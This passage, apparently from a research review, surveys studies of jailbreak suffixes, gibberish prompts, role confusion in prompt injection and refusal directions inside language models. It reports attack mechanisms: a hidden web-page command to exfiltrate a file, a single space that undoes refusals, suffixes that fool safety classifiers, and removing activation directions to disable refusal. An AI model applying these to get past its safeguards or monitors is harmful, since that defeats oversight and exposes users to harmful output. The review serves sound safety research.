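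The researchers think that "user" leads the model to attribute the praise to the person who asked for the grade, not to the student. The content of the praise mattered too, since grades fell when they replaced the positive words in the suffixes with their opposites. The template experiment has a weakness, because the search had fitted the suffixes to a model with the original template, so they were always likely to do worse on a model with a different one. Yamamura and Ganguli leave the search for new suffixes on the altered model to future work. Still, the effect shrank when they changed one feature of training, and no one has shown as much for brackets.

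### Measuring who the model takes to be speaking

Role confusion is also open to direct measurement. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each one inside the template markers for five roles: the system, the user, the assistant, the model's private reasoning, and the output of a tool such as a web browser. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the residual-stream vector $h$ at one token and gives a probability for each role $r$:

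$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constants $b_r$. Each passage appeared in all five roles, so its wording could not indicate the role. The probe had to rely on how the markers changed the activations.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, and found that the way the text was written almost completely outweighed its label. On the text of the model's reasoning, the probe gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% with the original markers, 83% with all the markers deleted, and 85% with the whole conversation inside the user's markers. In that last case, it gave the user role a probability of only 2%.

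Results for the other models were similar. The researchers took messages that people had sent to chatbots and labelled them as tool output. In all four models, the probe still assigned them mostly to the user, with average probabilities of 76% to 88%.

These measurements also predict behaviour. In 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. When the probe gave the command a low probability of coming from the user, the model obeyed about 2% of the time. At the highest probabilities, it obeyed 70% of the time. The surrounding text presented the command as the user's in 24% of all variants, and in every one of the 5% that the probe rated most likely to come from the user.

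A single space can affect whether a model reads text as reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so a first word such as "The" has no space before it. The tokeniser treats this as a different token from "The" with a space. Ye and colleagues found that only the version without the space strongly raised the probability of the reasoning role. In another experiment, they tested sentence structure by adding imitation reasoning to harmful requests, then rewriting its clipped, note-like sentences as normal prose while keeping the argument the same. The average probability of the reasoning role fell from 79% to 42%, and the share of requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 26%.

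This makes it much more plausible that a short string could confuse a model about whose text it is reading. But Ye and colleagues did not test gibberish suffixes, and it's hard to guess how their probe would classify one. The cue in their experiments is text that resembles somebody's style. A suffix full of brackets and markup might resemble tool output more than anything else, and developers train models to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Role confusion could then make the suffix less effective.

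The experiments also changed the text, not the activations. Rewriting a passage can alter many things besides its apparent role, so the close match between the probe and behaviour doesn't prove that the perceived role caused the behaviour. Proving that would require intervening on the activations.

### Punctuation can work without syntax

A single space can undo a refusal, and a space neither opens nor closes anything. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this by accident when an error in another experiment left an extra space after the chat template. That is the point where the model's reply begins, beyond the reach of a suffix in the user's text. They went on to test 100 harmful requests on a range of open models:

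| Model | Harmful replies without the space | Harmful replies with the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase. When they checked 80 replies by hand, they found that this method had classified 74 correctly.

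Their explanation starts with the tokeniser, which usually merges a space with the word that follows, so a space rarely appears as its own token. When it does, a number tends to come next. This happened 96% of the time in a sample of web text split with Llama-2's tokeniser, which Vicuna also uses. Vicuna never began its replies with a number when the template was intact, but it did so 82% of the time with the extra space. The number was the start of a numbered list, and refusals seldom take that form.

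To check this, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space at the front of each example for one copy. When requests had an extra space, that copy gave harmful replies to 23% of them, compared with 99% for the other copy. Llama-2 may be resistant for a similar reason, since it normally begins its replies with a space. The list explanation doesn't fit every model, because the original Llama's rate of harmful replies rose from 1% to 92% without any switch to numbers.

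This supports one part of the embedded-text hypothesis, that a formatting cue can outweigh refusal training by making some other kind of text the likely continuation. But the cue worked because of the text it usually appears with in training data, and nesting and quotation played no role. Lin and colleagues also placed single characters at the start of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave no harmful replies without them. An opening curly bracket, which usually starts a block of code, raised the rate of harmful replies to 4%, and the digit 1 raised it to 28%.

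It is also easy to find syntax in a string after the fact. By the token counts above, about 5.5% of the ASCII set consists of code tokens. The chance that 20 tokens drawn at random include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

About two-thirds of random strings would therefore contain some sign of code. A few random brackets will rarely match up, so we should expect unclosed brackets by chance.

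Chance doesn't explain everything, since square brackets were among the most common tokens in the strings that Geiping and colleagues found for Llama-2. The GCG searches in Gemma described earlier suggest that gradients underrate punctuation, so the method's gradient-based shortlist probably isn't why brackets are common. The brackets seem to help the attack, but not necessarily through their syntax. Some punctuation marks act as attention sinks, drawing far more attention than their content seems to warrant. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of GCG suffixes to the information that flows from them to the last tokens of the chat template, a mechanism that doesn't require brackets.

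GCG can also fool models that don't generate text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* covers attacks on four classifiers that judge whether text is safe. Separate searches exploited the same small set of neurons. These classifiers only return a verdict, so the attacks can't work by giving them an unfinished program or quotation to continue.

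Even when a reply closes a bracket left open earlier in the text, that doesn't show that the open bracket caused the model to write an insult. The closing bracket shows that the model was keeping track of the open one, but the model may well have closed it whatever caused the insult. To test the cause, someone would have to change the open bracket and see whether the insult disappeared.

### A test that could decide

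Such a test would start with a large set of suffixes that work on harmful requests and contain an opening bracket. Researchers would make one small change to each suffix and have people or a strong model judge the full replies.

| Change to the suffix | If syntax matters | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the opening bracket with another kind of opening bracket | Small loss | About the same loss as from similar swaps elsewhere |
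| Replace it with the matching closing bracket | Large loss | About the same loss as from similar swaps elsewhere |
| Add a closing bracket at the end | Large loss | About the same loss as from adding another symbol |

The comparison in the last column is essential because GCG fits the tokens of a suffix to one another, so almost any change may weaken it. The second row is the most informative because opening and closing brackets are similar symbols that occur in similar places but have opposite functions. If swapping one for the other weakened the suffix no more than swapping a comma for a semicolon, it would be hard to argue that the model was treating its reply as text inside brackets.

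A second experiment could look inside the model. Researchers would present the same harmless requests directly and as text inside programs or quotations, and find the direction $d$, with length one, that best separates the two at the template's last token. Suppose $m$ is the average component along $d$ for direct requests. If a suffix moves the activation $h$ towards embedded text, they could undo that part of the change:

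$$h' = h - (h \cdot d - m)\,d$$

If the hypothesis is right, the model would then refuse again, and an equally large change in a random direction would not make it refuse. If the model still complied, the resemblance to embedded text would be a side effect of the suffix, not the reason it works.

The essay-grading study suggests a third experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, but also train one copy to refuse harmful requests inside code and quotations. They would then run new GCG searches on both copies, which avoids the weakness of testing old suffixes on a new model. If suffixes work by making requests look embedded, they should be harder to find for the copy with the extra training, and any found should rely less on brackets and markup.

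## Whether unreadable strings carry meaning for the model

A suffix that overcomes a refusal might convey something to the model, or it might only disrupt the refusal. Replies to harmful requests rarely show which, because a compliant reply looks the same either way. Gibberish prompts that elicit harmless text avoid this problem, since there is no refusal to disrupt. If such a prompt makes a model write one particular sentence about a street in Minneapolis, something in the prompt must have led to that specific sentence, though it may have done so without carrying any meaning.

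### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to search for 20 tokens that would make a chat model reply with a target sentence. They tried 800 targets, 200 from each of four sources. The gibberish was the user's whole message, and a prompt succeeded only if the reply contained the target word for word.

| Source of the targets | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
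|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Corporate emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

Harmful statements were the easiest targets for all four models. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training doesn't extend to prompts so unlike ordinary text. They may be right, but the harmful statements also had the advantage of low perplexity. The two easiest sets, harmful statements and Wikipedia sentences, had the lowest average perplexity. The prompts also contained no readable harmful request for the model to refuse.

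The search succeeded less often for longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. Above 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. When the targets were random strings of tokens, fewer than 3% of searches succeeded.

A limit on how much a prompt can convey helps to explain these results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts, and a model that always picks the likeliest next token gives each of them exactly one reply. A prompt can therefore carry at most

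$$\log_2\left(32{,}000^{20}\right) \approx 299 \text{ bits}$$

A random target of 20 tokens needs all 299 bits, so the prompt would have to be a perfectly efficient code for it. Ordinary text needs far less, because the model can predict much of it. Twenty tokens of natural text take about 107 bits, at the 3.7 nats per token given earlier. For example, once Llama-2 has written "Hennepin Avenue is a", it needs little information from the prompt to continue with "major street in Minneapolis".

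The prompt that produced that sentence contains `wiki`, `hen`, `Road` and `Minnesota`, which seem related to it. On average, though, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens occurred in its target, and prompts that shared more tokens with their targets were not significantly more successful. Other tokens indicated the source of the text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and some prompts for headlines included "news" or "title".

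Some of the failures also suggest that the prompts carry meaning. One target described *Moskva* as the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna reproduced the sentence as far as "Russian" and then named a different band, as would be expected if the prompt conveyed only part of the target's meaning. When Cherepanova and Zou also counted replies very close in meaning to the target, Vicuna-7B's success rate on Wikipedia sentences rose from 66% to 80%. Most of the remaining failures were not close to the target. Llama-2 described one failed prompt as "a cryptic message".

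However, the content of the gibberish can't fully explain its success. Cherepanova and Zou compared the successful gibberish with a plain request, "Repeat this sentence:", followed by the target. For Wikipedia sentences, Llama-2-7B gave each target token a typical probability of about 55% after the gibberish and 15% after the plain request. The plain request contains the whole sentence, so the gibberish can't have done better by conveying more of it. It may have done better by making Llama-2 start with the sentence instead of a polite introduction. Vicuna-7B did better with the plain request (91%) than with the gibberish (77%).

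The researchers also looked at each model's final-layer vector at the last token of each prompt. On a two-dimensional map of these vectors, Llama-2's formed separate clusters for gibberish, natural prompts and random tokens, while Vicuna's gibberish prompts lay between the other two groups. This suggests that the models represent optimised gibberish differently from random tokens, but don't simply convert it into the state that a readable request would produce. The evidence is fairly weak. Such maps distort distances, and the final vector mostly reflects the next word, so the clusters could partly come from replies that begin differently.

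### Twins of readable prompts

Making a model write one sentence is a narrow test. Melamed and colleagues, whose garbled prompt about aerating soil appeared above, tried to match the whole range of replies that a readable prompt produces. They call the results *evil twins*. If $p^*$ is the readable prompt, $p$ its twin and $d$ a reply, the difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

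$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right]$$

The formula averages how much less probable replies to the readable prompt become when the model is given the twin instead. The soil twin's score of 3.7 means a typical reply is about 40 times less probable, which for a reply of 100 tokens is a drop of only about 4% per token. GPT-4's fluent guess at the prompt scored 19.4, which makes a typical reply about 270 million times less probable.

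Such a match establishes meaning only in the causal sense. Transfer to other models is better evidence about content, because models trained separately are unlikely to share arbitrary quirks. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of the twins, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku.

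Gemini Pro did slightly better than the model the twins were made for, probably because the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses. The twins look like damaged instructions that kept their important words. One still contains "data model for a driver on a car", and any good model could answer from that phrase.

Melamed and colleagues had expected to find a few such keywords among a lot of junk. To check, they replaced single tokens with a special marker for an unknown word. This changed the replies to the twins more than those to the readable prompts, so most of the apparent junk was affecting the replies.

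The effect of shuffling varied between models. Word order usually matters to a message, so a twin that still works after shuffling looks more like a bag of keywords or triggers. On the Pythia models, shuffling harmed the twins less than the readable prompts. On Mistral-7B it usually harmed the twins more, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference between the two.

### Taking the strings apart

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce a given continuation exactly. The continuations averaged about eight tokens. The researchers then removed tokens from each prompt one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

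Researchers could shorten 73% of the ten-token prompts, removing an average of 2.6 tokens from those they shortened. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 47% of the removed tokens but only 24% of the tokens that remained. So some of the gibberish is there only because the search had to fill ten positions.

Next, Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Most replacements changed the continuation badly, but about three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left it intact. The median number of substitutes was 15 and the average was 303, because a minority of tokens had a great many. They call these tokens *fillers*. Hundreds of unrelated words can replace a filler, but removing it stops the prompt from working. Tokens with few substitutes are *keywords*, and their substitutes tend to be related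 in meaning, as "Irish" is to "Ireland" and "Iran" to "Tehran".

People can partly tell which tokens are hard to replace. The four researchers read each prompt and its continuation, then labelled tokens as important or unimportant. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes, and the others had a median of 15.

Changing one token in an unreadable prompt sometimes seems to change the output according to the token's meaning, but this is not typical. One prompt containing "Phoenix" made the model write about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada. If the string worked only as a whole, this change should have broken it. However, only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. Even among those, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the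 old one in only 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token.

The last token usually leads naturally into the continuation, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never remove or replace it without changing the output. A prompt containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ended with "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". Another contained "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark, after which the model wrote a sentence from a film review. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these prompts never occur in the training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in natural text.

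Many of these prompts are somewhat like compressed instructions, with a few words that set the topic and a last token that sets the grammar. Order matters too. When the researchers shuffled everything except the last token, the continuations had an average overlap with the originals of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Ordinary text behaved in much the same way. The researchers could remove 61% of the tokens from natural passages averaging 39 tokens without changing the continuation, but the model no longer produced that continuation when they shuffled the remaining tokens. So a model's tolerance for stripped-down input isn't limited to gibberish. The results may apply less well to chat models. The researchers could shorten only 27% of the optimised prompts for the chat version of OLMo-7B, an open model, compared with 60% for the version without chat training.

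### What the prompts look like inside the model

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model with a whole-word vocabulary on children's stories, so that its twins would contain no word fragments. They scored each token by how much the replies changed when it was removed. Nouns were the most common tokens overall, and punctuation was prominent among the most influential. Natural prompts showed the same pattern.

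In the story model, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" was a list of unrelated words, such as `Bananas goat Jazz`, ending in a full stop. The full stop scored 16.2, and no other token in the twin scored above 2.8. In the original, the full stop scored 14.8 and "Tom" scored 7.7. The twin also contains "Tom", but the name isn't among its three most influential tokens. Most of the twin's effect seems to come from indicating that a sentence in a children's story has just ended, with little information about which sentence it was.

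The twins also used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. The researchers suggest that the search tends to select poorly trained tokens, like the glitch tokens described earlier, so the rare tokens may be there for reasons unrelated to meaning.

A simple classifier using only a few of the model's activations could tell twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. The researchers set those activations to zero to test whether they made the twins work. In most layers, this disturbed the output about as much for natural prompts as for twins. These activations therefore don't seem to play a special role in how gibberish affects the output.

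They also compared twins and originals at each layer by converting the last token's vector into next-token probabilities, as the model does after the final layer. In chat models, the predictions for a twin and its original began close together, drifted apart in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without chat training, they tended to differ from the early layers on.

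The convergence at the end is expected, because the researchers selected the twins for producing similar replies. The middle layers are more informative, because the two prompts should already be close there if the model first translates a twin into the same internal description as the readable prompt. Their divergence is evidence against that version of the representational claim but doesn't rule it out, since next-token predictions from a middle layer are a crude measure and could miss content that the two prompts share.

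### Asking questions about a garbled text

To see whether people have understood a text, we usually ask them questions about it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, did this with garbled strings. For a readable text $S$, they searched for a string $S'$ from which several models could recover it:

$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

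Here $M$ ranges over the models used in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ ranges over instructions such as "translate this into natural language". One of the original texts was a report that the share price of a company called GoldMine had risen by 20% in a week. The garbled version still contains "stock", "GoldMine" and "20%", mixed with pieces of German and code.

They then asked plain questions about the garbled texts. Some texts stated invented facts, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Others were easy maths problems, which require knowing how the quantities relate. The researchers also tested the search's starting strings, which were the original words in random order with exclamation marks mixed in.

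| Texts and models | Readable text | Shuffled words | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, models used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, models used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

This is good evidence of meaning in the content sense. Five models that played no part in the search, including GPT-4o, could answer questions the search had never used. Duan and colleagues had optimised the strings for translation into natural language, and when they asked for those translations, the output reproduced 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the maths problems word for word.

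The strings don't amount to a secret language, though, because they started from the original words and still contain many of them. When the researchers excluded those words, the results were much worse.

Duan and colleagues think the model filters out the noise and works out how the remaining words fit together. Their evidence is that removing a word from the original text usually changes the model's final vector more than removing an added token does. But on the maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 50% with the optimised strings and 18% with the shuffled words from which the search began. If the added tokens were only noise, the optimised strings should have done no better than the shuffled words, so some of those tokens must help, perhaps by indicating how the words belong together.

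Their evidence about internal representations is harder to interpret. As the model read the question after the text, its vectors for the garbled and readable versions became more alike. The researchers take this as a sign that the question helps the model reconstruct the original. But both versions end with the same question, which would make the vectors more alike even if the model had understood none of the garbled text.

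They also tested whether a model could learn from such strings. They took 1,000 instructions with model answers, garbled the instructions, left the answers readable, and fine-tuned three models on the result. On a broad set of ordinary test questions, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it scored after training on readable instructions. It scored 62.7% with random tokens in place of the instructions and 63.1% with no instructions. The model therefore learned something from the garbled strings that it didn't learn from random tokens. Garbled instructions helped Gemma-2-9B less. It scored 60.5% with either garbled or readable instructions and 58.2% with none, so most of what it learned must have come from the answers.

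### System prompts that have nothing to do with the task

In all these experiments, the search had some readable text to recover or reproduce. *Spurious Prompts*, by Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), used a search with no such text. The researchers had a language model write system prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that used words related to the task. They kept the prompts that gave another model the highest accuracy, asked for variations on them and repeated the process.

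Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven sets of test questions with the best of these irrelevant prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts that an existing tool had optimised for each task and 60.1% with the best general-purpose method. On the three smaller models, a conventional method did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts. On Qwen3.5-27B, a single irrelevant prompt for all seven sets worked as well as a separate one for each, which suggests that the prompt changed how the model answers in general.

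Batorski and colleagues then asked for prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the gibberish prompts, 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts, 49.6% with prompts optimised for those questions and 41.1% with the best general-purpose method. The gibberish prompts included a little plain English to set the answer format, which may account for some of the gain.

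Gibberish did much worse when the researchers pursued a more specific goal, making the model choose option A every time. Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of the questions with readable prompts and 56.7% with gibberish. Despite their name, the readable prompts weren't entirely irrelevant, because the researchers had asked for themes of coming first. Meaning seems to have mattered here because the prompt had to convey a particular choice, whereas changing accuracy only required shifting the model's habits, which gibberish could do.

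These prompts have meaning in the causal sense but show little sign of it in the content sense. They also generally worked poorly on other models and tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on school maths problems with a readable prompt that the search had chosen for medical questions, compared with 89.7% with one chosen for the maths problems. Instructions about the answer's format may explain part of the drop, but such dependence on the model and task is more typical of an arbitrary trigger than of a message.

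### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

Other experiments use readable text but split it into tokens in unusual ways. A tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, it might represent "cat" as one token even though it also has a token for each letter. These other splits almost never appear in training.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three chat models English text split into tokens at random. Across 20 sets of test questions, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Qwen kept 90.8% even when every letter was a separate token. A model can therefore recover meaning from token sequences very unlike those in its training data, which makes it more plausible that it could also recover meaning from the word fragments in optimised strings.

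Models without chat training reacted differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave one a letter-by-letter request for a recipe, it wrote that it was "glade tio hear" about the user's guests. The model had identified the topic but seems to have treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and continued in the same style. Fine-tuning on instructions and replies largely removed the problem. The researchers traced the improvement to separating the instruction and the reply into two turns, which lets the model answer a strange message without imitating it. Chat training may therefore make models better at responding sensibly to gibberish.

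English may be a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages. Random splits hurt Llama-3.1-8B most, reducing its performance by an average of 23.8%. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many small pieces.

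A model can still understand a request after these changes but fail to refuse it. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that models were more likely to comply with a harmful request when the same wording was split into unusual tokens. They suggest that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly for text split in the standard way, while the model also understands text split in other ways.

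A hidden message can't explain this result, because the text contains only the original request. The model understands the content of the request and answers it, but the training that should have made it refuse has less effect. A gibberish suffix could weaken a refusal in a similar way, by moving the model into a state that safety training didn't cover, even if the suffix meant nothing.

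## How a suffix weakens the refusal signal and sets the first words of the reply

Before a chat model writes anything, its activations indicate whether it will refuse. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can predict refusal from the middle layers of many models. If a suffix works by weakening refusal, adding it to a harmful request should reduce this internal refusal signal and change the first words of the reply.

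### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, isolated the signal by subtraction. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the request. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

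Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at a given layer and token. Each combination of layer and token gives its own $r$. The researchers considered only vectors that caused refusals when added and hardly affected harmless requests when removed, and kept the one whose removal best prevented refusals. The refusal direction $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length one, and $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how strongly an activation $h$ expresses it.

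Suppose activations consist of only two numbers. The harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so $r$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model refuses whenever the strength exceeds 4. A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a strength of 7, so the model refuses. If a suffix changes the activation to (5, 0), the strength drops to 3 and the model complies. The first number is still 5, so the model may have kept other information about the request. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the probability of refusal changes gradually instead of at a sharp threshold.

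To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues removed it from every activation, at every layer and token:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

This largely disabled refusal in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding $r$ at one layer had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

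With the direction removed, Llama-3-8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so removing it doesn't just block certain words. The system prompt also affects whether a model complies. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests, but only 22.6% when given its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead. They found that models without chat training, which don't refuse requests, also express the direction strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to something the model already represented. A fall in the signal could mean either that the model became less inclined to refuse or that it stopped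 representing the request as dangerous.

### What one suffix did to the signal

Arditi and colleagues generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens with their own version of GCG, each optimised for a single harmful request. One of them worked on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. It mixes scraps of code, such as `footnote(grid=`, with English and German words.

They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each once on its own, once with this suffix and once with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. This similarity is the strength divided by the activation's length. It was high for the bare requests and stayed high with the random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

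They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the fall. Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so projecting that output onto $\hat r$ shows how much the head contributes to the signal. The eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests contributed far less when the adversarial suffix was appended, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

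The random control suffixes show that adding 20 junk tokens isn't enough to lower the signal. The GCG suffix was bound to change the activation at the last template token, because the model computes the first word of its reply there and GCG selected the suffix to change that word. But the search didn't guarantee that the change would be along this direction, or that it would bring the activation so close to that of a harmless request.

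The suffix experiment also does not show that the drop in the refusal signal caused the model to comply. To test this, the researchers would have had to restore the signal with the suffix still in place and see whether the model refused again. The removal experiments make a causal role likely, since lowering the same signal directly also makes the model comply.

The more serious limit is that the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues say they would have preferred to study more, but had trouble finding suffixes that worked across requests and models. Their suffix was unusual in working so widely, and the other 99 might have bypassed refusals in a different way.

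### Does the model still register the harm?

A suffix can't change the vectors for the request, so they still hold any information the model has extracted by the end of the request. The suffix can change whether that information reaches the template tokens, where the reply begins.

Some evidence suggests that harm and refusal are separate signals. Arditi and colleagues note that Andy Zou and others, in separate work from 2023, found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and others that a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the template tokens have separate causal effects. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

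*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to compare three other kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Requests reworded by another model did the reverse, and requests disguised as code lowered both. The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its harmful answers, strongly for the first two kinds of attack and moderately for the third. The researchers think it returned too late to change the course of the reply.

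Chua and colleagues left out GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already studied it. But Arditi and colleagues measured only the refusal direction, so their results can't show which of these patterns a suffix follows. The two signals are also hard to tell apart in some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, their directions are most alike around layer 12 and become nearly perpendicular only in the late layers.

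In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They collected about 10,000 attack prompts, made with GCG and several other methods, and kept those where the model refused the original request but complied with the altered one. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They then measured each head's contribution to the refusal direction on harmless requests, harmful requests and successful attacks.

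In Llama-3, the attacks weakened the contributions of 21 heads, mostly in the first four layers, and strengthened those of 17 others, mostly in layers 5 to 12. In Llama-2, they weakened 20 and strengthened 19. The original request affected both groups similarly. The difference came from the text the attacks added, which lowered the contribution of a typical head in the weakened group by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of a typical head in the strengthened group by about as much.

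To test the weakened heads, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs away from refusal on ordinary harmful requests, with no attack text. Doing this to eight heads made Llama-3 comply with 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few early heads is therefore enough to disable refusal, though the researchers say real attacks may also work in other ways.

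Yin and colleagues' evidence that the harm signal survives is less convincing. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' contributions fell from 0.397 on harmful requests to 0.222 under attack in Llama-2 (about 56% remained), and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3 (about 72%). But these averages ignore sign, so a head that pushed strongly against refusal would count as part of the surviving signal. They also measured everything along the refusal direction, so what remains can be called a representation of harm only if we assume that this direction carries harm as well as refusal.

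This may explain why Yin and colleagues' results look different from those for Qwen 1.8B, where the signal fell to the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues measured the whole activation, a sum that includes each head's contribution. If one head contributes +3 and another −3, they add up to zero even though both are active. The difference could also come from the models or the attacks, since Yin and colleagues did not report results for GCG suffixes alone.

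### Refusal-escape directions

If a model can register harm and still comply, there should be changes to its input that affect only the second of these. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $g$ be the slope of a score for answering over refusing with respect to every number in the input embeddings. A small step along $g$ moves the model towards answering as quickly as possible. Let $U$ contain the directions that change how harmful the model takes the input to be, and let $P_U\,g$ be the part of $g$ that lies in $U$. The rest is

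$$R = g - P_U\,g$$

If $R$ is nonzero, a small step along it makes the model more likely to answer without changing how harmful the model rates the request. Chen and colleagues call such directions *refusal-escape directions*. If $R$ is zero, a small change to the input can make an answer more likely only by lowering that rating.

They also prove that removing these directions may conflict with answering harmless requests well. The proof treats the model's computations as analytic functions, whose values in a small region determine their values throughout any connected region containing it. If the attention and feed-forward layers had to cancel $R$ exactly for all harmful inputs in some region, this would also determine their outputs for harmless inputs, which might differ from what good answers require. The proof assumes exact cancellation, so it doesn't rule out a model in which $R$ is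 too small to help an attacker.

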